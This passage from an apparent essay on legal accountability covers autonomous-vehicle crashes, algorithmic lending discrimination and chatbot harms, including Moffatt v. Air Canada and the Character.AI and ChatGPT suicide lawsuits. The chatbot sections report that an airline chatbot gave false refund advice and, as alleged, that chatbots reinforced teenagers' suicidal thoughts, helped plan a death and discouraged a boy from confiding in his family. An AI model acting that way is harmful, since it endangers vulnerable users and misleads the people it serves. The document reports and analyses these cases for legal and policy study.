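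The trial did more for answerability than Uber's settlement had. Many earlier lawsuits over Tesla's driving systems had ended before a trial, but this one let jurors examine the company's internal evidence. Electrek reports that Tesla denied that certain data from the crash existed, that an outside researcher retrieved it, and that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. A company has not answered to a family that has to hire an expert to find out what the company already knows.

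The verdict did not require Tesla to change any cars. The main fix had come earlier, in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen their checks on drivers' attention. The recall followed an investigation by the federal road safety regulator, which did not need to decide how much blame Tesla deserved. The recall also reached far more drivers than one lawsuit could.

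### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. The human driver fled, and the woman survived with serious injuries.

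Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing that part. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. It concluded that the staff who met regulators had intended the video to show the dragging without their having to describe it, and it blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator.

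California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later paid $112,500 to a state regulator and $1.5 million to a federal one. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit cost Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

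The human driver started the accident, and the dragging came from a software error that Cruise may not have foreseen. Deciding how much blame the company deserved for the woman's injuries would require a detailed study of its testing. Its failure to mention the dragging is easier to judge, because its staff knew about it, were talking to people who had a right to hear about it, and could have told them in one sentence. Even if nobody planned to deceive anyone, hoping that officials would notice the worst part of a video for themselves is not a serious attempt to answer for what happened. On Kiener's account, a company that took proper care can clear itself by explaining what it did. Cruise gave up that chance and committed a new wrong, for which it deserved blame whether or not it was at fault for the crash.

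The omission was also dangerous. Cruise's taxis stayed on the road for three weeks with the software that had caused one of them to drag the woman, and regulators could have acted sooner if they had known about the dragging on the first day. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November to correct the fault. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior staff. The criminal case was against only the company, so Vasquez, who had much less power than any of these executives, remains the only individual with a conviction from either crash.

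### Driverless taxis in 2026

In January 2026 a driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a parked car. Waymo said its taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using a computer model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

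If that is right, the crash is fairly close to the careful-lorry case, and the taxi did better than a person would have. But Waymo's comparison starts when the child appeared, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly because children were arriving at school. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation that covers this point, which is sensible because a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own comparison.

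Crash totals are even harder to interpret. Claims Journal reported that Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin had 14 crashes in their first eight months, but that number alone does not show who caused them. Before the death in Tempe, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

### Britain's rules

Britain has tried to settle some of these questions in advance. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself must compensate the people the vehicle injures. In the careful-lorry case, the family would have to show that the lorry was driving itself and at least partly caused the death, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer could then try to recover the money from anyone legally responsible, such as the developer. If nobody was,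 the insurer would bear the loss and pass it on through its premiums.

This rule moves the difficult argument about software from the family to an insurer, which has experts and can afford to wait. The family may still face a dispute about fault, because a court can reduce the payment if the victim was careless. Herzberg's family might have received less under this rule.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must accept responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives before the vehicle can go on the road. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity, and it will usually be the manufacturer or the developer. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. A person in the driver's seat is not guilty of a driving offence for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over if the vehicle signals them to and gives them enough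 time. If nobody is in a position to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

These rules should protect many people from becoming moral crumple zones, because the law no longer treats them as drivers when they are not driving. But a safety driver testing an unapproved system, as Vasquez was, would still be responsible for the car, and so would someone using a driver-assistance system like Autopilot. The Act does make it an offence to market such a system in a way that is likely to make people think the car can drive itself, which addresses one of the main complaints against Tesla.

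It also covers conduct like Cruise's. An authorised company commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and a more serious one if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must name an individual who is responsible for that information and can also be prosecuted. This is a good way to stop a hundred employees from each assuming that somebody else will tell regulators about the dragging, provided the named person is senior enough to find out what happened.

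Regulators will be able to fine a company, suspend its authorisation or order it to put right the harm it has caused, without having to show that anyone deserves punishment. Much of this still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

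## Credit decisions made by algorithms

Unlike someone hurt in a crash, an applicant refused by a lender's software usually can't tell whether something went wrong. Lenders are supposed to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, and she doesn't know what happened to anyone else who applied. If the software refuses too many people from one group, thousands of applicants may each lose only a few hundred dollars by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, and often nobody intended it.

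### How a neutral rule can produce a gap

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two racial groups, A and B. In each group, 700 applicants have a good record of paying their debts. The lender used to approve all of these applicants and nobody else, but it now also refuses anyone who attended a college whose former students often default on their loans. More of group B's applicants went to such colleges.

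| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with good payment records | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, attended a high-default college | 70 | 280 |
| Approved without the college rule | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Approved with the college rule | 630 (63%) | 420 (42%) |

The software does not use race as an input, yet group B's approval rate is now 21 percentage points lower than group A's. The college rule may still be useful to the lender. Suppose 10% of the 350 people it excludes would have defaulted, compared with 5% of the other applicants with good records. The lender then avoids 35 bad loans but also refuses 315 people who would have repaid, 252 of them in group B. None of the 252 can point to an error in her own case, because her application looks just like those of the 28 people in group B who would have defaulted.

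The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) defines the two kinds of lending discrimination that US law recognises. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a prohibited classification, such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral has unequal results for groups defined by such a classification. There is no disparate treatment if the lender added the college rule only to reduce defaults, but there is if a manager chose the rule because it would keep group B out, even though the software and the approval rates would be exactly the same.

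A gap in approval rates does not by itself make a lender liable for disparate impact. Lenders have traditionally had a defence if their policy meets a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory policy could not reasonably meet as well. The case against the college rule would therefore depend largely on whether other information predicts default as well as the applicant's college does.

### The Apple Card inquiry

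In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

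The New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Its staff used regression analysis, a statistical method that can estimate whether sex makes a difference among applicants who are otherwise alike. They found similar outcomes for women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, and no evidence of either kind of discrimination. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator by citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

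A couple's two credit limits are weak evidence of discrimination, much weaker than the evidence against it from 400,000 applications. But comparing people with the same credit characteristics cannot show whether a lender should use those characteristics. In the college example, an investigator who compared applicants who had the same payment records and went to the same kind of college would find no racial gap.

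The regulator recognised that lawful credit scores in general can similarly carry forward the effects of past discrimination. Its example was payday loans, which are short-term and expensive. Payday lenders do not usually report loans that borrowers repay, but credit reports often include the unpaid ones. Someone who has to use these lenders because mainstream banks do not serve her neighbourhood can therefore damage her credit record by defaulting but cannot improve it by repaying.

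The complaints were better founded as complaints about answerability. A customer service agent could not explain the difference between the entrepreneur's limit and his wife's, and new customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period once the complaints became public, which suggests it could have reviewed its decisions sooner.

### Earnest's student loans

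In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change how it lends, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denied breaking any law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

The formal agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default. The office alleged that using this rate, which is much like the college rule in the example, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, without considering whether they could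 repay.

Human judgement was also part of the problem, because Earnest's staff could override the model until 2018. The office alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. For example, an employee could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office also alleged that Earnest built a later model at least partly to reproduce the decisions it had made under the earlier one. If so, the new model could have repeated the staff's inconsistent choices after the staff had stopped making them.

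Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and college rankings in its models, and to end the green card rule. It must test its models for discrimination every year and whenever it changes them, keep records of each decision for four years, and use models that people can interpret. It must also let employees report concerns about bias without reprisals, and send the state regular reports on its compliance.

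### Whom to blame and who could sue

In the college example, no one seems to deserve much blame. Nobody wished group B any harm, and the lender had a business reason for its rule. Earnest's alleged conduct is closer to negligence. People chose the inputs and weights for the company's first refinancing model, a scorecard, so a learning system could not have introduced the Cohort Default Rate by itself. The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that its compliance officer never received any of the required written confirmations that new lending criteria were fair. If that is right, somebody should have noticed that the confirmations were missing.

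This kind of carelessness deserves some blame, but probably not much for any one employee. A manager would deserve much more if she had seen the racial gap in test results, known of an equally good alternative and kept the old rule because changing it was a nuisance.

Compensation works poorly for a different reason. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, who then refinances $30,000 elsewhere at a rate one percentage point higher. She pays about $300 more in the first year, far less than a lawsuit would cost. To show that the rule had a disparate impact, she would also need the lender's data on thousands of other applicants. If all 252 people in group B lost the same amount, their combined first-year loss would be about $75,600. That could make a group lawsuit worth pursuing, but only after somebody had discovered the pattern. Claimants in Europe can't use the European Union's new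 product liability rules, which do not cover discrimination.

A public authority avoids some of these problems because it can demand the data and does not need to show what each applicant lost. The Massachusetts agreement leaves applicants free to bring their own claims against Earnest. It allows but does not require the attorney general to pass some of the $2.5 million on to consumers, so the people Earnest refused may receive nothing.

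### Reasons for a refusal

Credit is one of the few areas where the law already requires companies to explain their software's decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons. The New York regulator noted that this duty does not extend to the amount or terms of credit a lender grants, so the entrepreneur's wife had no right to know why her limit was low.

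A lender can follow this procedure and still give the wrong reasons. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times omitted factors used in the company's models, such as the Cohort Default Rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the software had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its result. An applicant given a false reason might have spent a year paying off a credit card when the real obstacle was her college's Cohort Default Rate.

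The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a broader right. When a fully automated decision about them affects them significantly, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has decided two important cases about credit scores.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. But the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The German court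 had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The CJEU's ruling is a sensible answer to the mismatch between duties and knowledge in long supply chains, because it puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was calculated.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the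 result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet in 2019 to explain its credit assessment, and the customer was still trying to enforce that order when the CJEU ruled more than five years later. Few people would fight that long over a €10 phone contract, so the right to an explanation will probably do little for most applicants unless regulators enforce it for them.

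These duties give applicants part of what answerability requires. If the lender in the college example told a woman in group B that it had refused her because of her college, she would have an accurate explanation of the output, but she could still reasonably ask the lender to justify a rule that counts other people's defaults against her. Telling applicants what would have changed the result has a similar limit. It is useful to learn that a smaller debt would have led to approval, but an applicant can't change which college she attended ten years ago.

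The GDPR comes closer to answerability than the US notice does. When a company makes an automated decision in order to enter into a contract, the applicant can normally give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. But she still sees only her own case. All 280 people in group B could receive honest, clear explanations without any of them learning that the lender refuses group B four times as often under the college rule. Only someone with access to all the applications, such as a regulator, can ask the lender to justify that difference.

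### Searching for a fairer model

To fix the problem, the lender could look for another way to avoid the same number of bad loans. For example, it might replace the college rule with one that refuses applicants whose bank accounts ran out of money in the past year.

| | College rule | Bank account rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with good records refused | 350 | 350 |
| Bad loans avoided | 35 | 35 |
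| Group A's approval rate | 63% | 55% |
| Group B's approval rate | 42% | 50% |
| Gap | 21 points | 5 points |

The new rule is just as useful to the lender and much less discriminatory. Real lenders can search for such alternatives fairly easily by training many models on the same records. Several of these models will often predict defaults about equally well but lead the lender to refuse different people.

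But a lender may look for a better alternative and not find one. Goldman Sachs offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let it use their record of buying Apple devices. It ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. Removing a suspect input may not be enough either. If Earnest's models had used home addresses, for example, these might have carried much of the same information about race as the Cohort Default Rate. Testing for this is awkward in the United States because lenders generally may not ask credit card or student loan applicants about their race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses.

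A better model also does little for the people the old one refused. Earnest stopped using the Cohort Default Rate nearly eight years before it settled with Massachusetts. By then, many of the applicants it had refused would have given up or borrowed elsewhere, and a fair new model could not refund the extra interest that those borrowers had paid. The lender could at least write to the applicants it had refused, explain the mistake and invite them to apply again.

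### The dispute over disparate impact in US law

It is now less clear that US lenders must search for a fairer model. For nearly 50 years, federal regulations treated disparate impact as a form of discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those regulations, reversed this position in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The agency had received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

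On 29 October the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued to overturn the change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The change does not affect disparate treatment, which remains illegal. Mortgage applicants may also rely on the Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. People who apply for credit cards or student loans depend more on state law. Massachusetts based much of its case against Earnest on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but also alleged that the company's practices were unfair under the state's consumer protection law. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact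 rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down.

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Act lacks the language about effects found in the other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The old regulations relied instead on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, which address effects fairly clearly. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The outcome may therefore depend on how much weight judges give to such reports when the law itself does not mention effects.

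Whether lenders ought to be liable for disparate impact is a separate question. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) explains the mortgage bankers' objection that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The objection has some merit. If the lender in the example switches to the bank account rule, it approves 80 fewer people in group A and 80 more in group B, and it makes the switch partly because of the racial results. However, it does not consider anyone's race when deciding an application, and it avoids just as many bad loans. The objection would be stronger if the lender had to accept more defaults to narrow the gap, but the traditional defence protects a lender that has no equally good alternative.

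Supporters of disparate-impact liability reply that discrimination persists in lending, sometimes disguised in products that use AI. Rouzer cites evidence that, as of 2023, lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. This does not show how much of the difference is due to discrimination, because the applicants may have differed in other ways. The better argument is that software has no motives and the people who build it may never think about race, so a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination will not cover most of the harm that lending models do. Such a law also gives lenders a reason not to test their models, because a lender that finds a racial gap and keeps the rule that causes it is easier to accuse of intending it.

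## Chatbots that misled or harmed their users

Chatbots cause harm through what they write, so a user who was misled can often produce the text as evidence. This made one early case about a refund fairly easy to decide. Cases about suicide are much harder, because a transcript does not show whether the user would have died anyway.

### An airline's refund advice

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the round trip and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on another page of its website, excluded claims made after travel.

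In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because employers are generally vicariously liable for what their employees do in the course of their work.

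The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees. The tribunal did not have to identify a careless employee or ask whether the airline deserved to suffer. It also did not learn how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave it no information about that.

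If the airline had described thorough testing, it might have had a defence, and Moffatt would have borne the loss. It would be simpler to hold companies to whatever their chatbots promise. That also seems fair, because a company can correct its chatbot, while a customer has no particular reason to check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt waited 15 months for a fairly small sum. A year before the decision, an Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ordered only a payment, so any other traveller who had relied on the same answer would have needed a separate claim.

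### Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies

Moffatt's award made up for almost all of the harm, but no payment could do that for Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months using Character.AI, an app in which people chat with fictional characters. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced the suicidal thoughts he confided to it. *Character.AI Lawsuits*, from her lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, describes the claims as defective design and failure to warn parents.

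Both claims were easier to bring if the app was a product, because American strict liability for defects applies to products and courts have generally not treated ideas as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the mistake was in the book's ideas. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. A chatbot has something in common with both the book and the charts, since it is engineered but people use it mainly for what it writes.

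In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not from ideas expressed in it. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot, because what it says results from how the company trained it. If a company trains a character never to leave its role, and it therefore stays in role when a child mentions suicide, the fault is in both the design and the words. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

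Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive a chatbot's output, whether or not the chatbot has any right to speak. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

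The company's argument has some merit. If text from a language model had no free-speech protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it. But treating output as speech would not excuse every harm it causes. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. It is hard to see why a company should have a constitutional right to do this through a chatbot when a person has no such right.

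Conway's ruling came before any trial, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. It does not bind other courts.

### What the settlements left unanswered

In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. The terms were not immediately available. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October. No jury heard the case, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's view of what counts as a product. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects litigation to continue for a long time.

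The settlements also leave the public without an account of what the company knew and when, and of how much of the money came from Google. Another parent testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI was fighting to keep the family's lawsuit "out of public view", and asked Congress to preserve families' right to a public hearing in court.

Families do not deserve blame for settling, since a trial could have exposed a dead child's private messages to strangers. But other parents also have an interest in the answers, and a state can seek those answers without asking a bereaved family to give up a settlement. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders the day after the settlement filing in Garcia's case.

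Character.AI had already made its most important repair in October 2025, when it announced that within a month it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). No court had found the company liable at that point. But the lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, so it is not good evidence that companies will repair dangerous products when nobody is suing them.

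### The suits over ChatGPT

The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes a similar suit that Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, brought against OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

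In their complaint, the Raines object mainly to the chatbot's design: its memory of personal details across conversations, its humanlike expressions of sympathy, and its tendency to agree with the user. They also allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing to release the model before a Google launch, and that its monitoring software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm but nothing ended the conversations.

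In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The defence of misuse is the least convincing of these. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some would talk about suicide, and a prohibition in the terms of use does not make such conversations less likely. A carmaker could hardly defend a weak seat belt by pointing out that the driver was speeding. The defence would be stronger if the user were an adult who had worked hard to defeat the safeguards, but a developer that knew the user's method was common should still have prepared for it.

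Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter more to causation than to fault. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who are already unwell, so its developer has to design for them. Negligence law similarly requires a defendant who carelessly injures an unusually fragile person to pay for the whole injury, including the part a healthier person would have escaped.

The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it took some care. But after dozens of referrals had changed nothing, one more was unlikely to help, and OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to do something else, such as stopping the conversation or alerting a parent. The month the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September 2025.

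States have since brought their own cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The eight states' cases are at an early stage. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

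A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers about safety does not usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's lawsuit.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have a duty to protect the people in their custody. Many courts now ask whether suicide was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. This test favours families like the Raines, because the danger is highly foreseeable when a child talks repeatedly about suicide in a conversation. It also seems a better test for suicidal children, whose decisions are hardly free and informed.

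A family must still show that the person would more likely than not have lived if the company had taken proper care. Suppose a company carelessly leaves a safeguard out of its chatbot, 20 users die by suicide in a year, and no evidence distinguishes one death from another.

| | A safeguard that would have prevented 5 deaths | A safeguard that would have prevented 12 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it would have saved a given person | 25% | 60% |
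| Families who can prove causation | None | All 20 |
| Deaths that the company's carelessness caused | 5 | 12 |
| Deaths that the company pays for | 0 | 20 |

The company pays too little in one case and too much in the other. A court could instead award each family a share of its loss equal to the chance that the safeguard would have worked. With the weaker safeguard, 20 families would each receive a quarter of their loss, so the company would pay the equivalent of five full awards. Some courts do this when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. Proportional awards give the company the right incentive, though no family would recover its full loss.

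Real cases usually differ in what the transcripts show. If a transcript shows that a boy was about to talk to his mother and the chatbot persuaded him not to, his family has a much stronger claim than the family of someone who mentioned suicide once and then asked for help with homework. Companies should therefore keep these records and give them to bereaved families promptly, with some protection for what the child would have wanted kept private.

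### When knowledge of a danger makes a company blameworthy

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was some 1.2 million people. Whether a company is blameworthy for harm to such users depends heavily on whether it knew that its product was making some of them worse, or that it could protect them better, and on why it did not act. Knowing that it has such users does not by itself make it blameworthy, since a suicide helpline knows that nearly all its callers are in distress.

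State attorneys general allege that Character Technologies had the more serious kind of knowledge. In a court notice that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises, they say the company marketed its app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". If managers understood the risk to children and kept quiet to protect the app's growth, they would deserve blame much as the manager who deleted the lorry's bad test results does. They would deserve it even if nobody could show that the app had caused a particular death.

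OpenAI's software allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages, but software can flag a message without any person reading it, so it does not follow that anybody at OpenAI knew about him. Reading the messages of everyone in distress would also invade the privacy of over a million people a week. But a company that builds a system to detect danger has to decide what to do when the system finds it. If OpenAI decided to do nothing, or never considered the question, it could have been negligent even if no employee had heard of Adam.

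Blame also depends on what a developer could have foreseen at the time. In 2022 a developer might reasonably have failed to predict that teenagers would form intense attachments to chatbots. After Garcia's widely reported suit in October 2024, any company that offered a humanlike chatbot to children had notice of the danger.

### When the company goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, since the company had spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025 while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. But the lawsuits made the company hard to rescue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer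 from 28 potential buyers* that a bank approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and received one unusable proposal, because the legal and regulatory risk was "too great".

Disney agreed to pay Character.AI $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims, and paid $7.5 million of that before the bankruptcy. On 2 December the company announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app, brand and AI models. The winning bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two deals would therefore bring in about $37.2 million in cash on top of the $7.5 million Disney had already paid.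 The company had more than $50 million of debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

Injured people are normally unsecured creditors in an American bankruptcy, so they share whatever remains after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. If $10 million remained for $50 million of unsecured claims, a family owed $5 million would receive $1 million. Insurance might add something. Families who settled in January may already have received the company's share of their settlements, but the terms are secret. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address how the lawsuits will be treated. The company lists Pennsylvania and Kentucky among its 20 largest unsecured creditors, so states that acted to protect children could compete with families for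 the same money.

Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and a family that has not yet sued could lose out entirely. The company says that its roughly 163 million current and past users are not creditors, so it planned to tell them about the case through its blog and app instead of by post or email, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). That is reasonable for someone who used the app casually and then deleted it. But a child whom the app seriously harmed may have a claim, and parents who have never seen the blog could miss the deadline by which creditors must usually submit their claims.

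According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Buyers pay more for an app without old lawsuits attached, which leaves more money for creditors, including families. The new owner can also earn money from the app without owing anything to the people the app has already harmed.

Preventing further harm need not depend on who compensates people for past harm. Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia listed conditions for any buyer. These included proper age checks, limits on children's conversations, safeguards for users in crisis, the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and a chance for everyone to delete their data before a sale. The states pointed out that the existing ban on open-ended chat for children was voluntary and that a buyer could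 reverse it. The company then drew up a standard sale contract that included none of their conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The judge overruled the states' objections to the auction rules, but at their urging the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine users' privacy.

In response to some of the states' demands, the company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. Users registered more than 2.1 million US accounts as belonging to minors, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But until recently the app relied on children to give their real age, and the states think it probably classed many of them as adults. The buyer will receive those children's conversations. The company may also have trained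 its models on children's conversations, and the states have asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. Jones supports the states and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. A pause would protect children's privacy, but a long one could use up the money available to injured families, because the company is still losing money.

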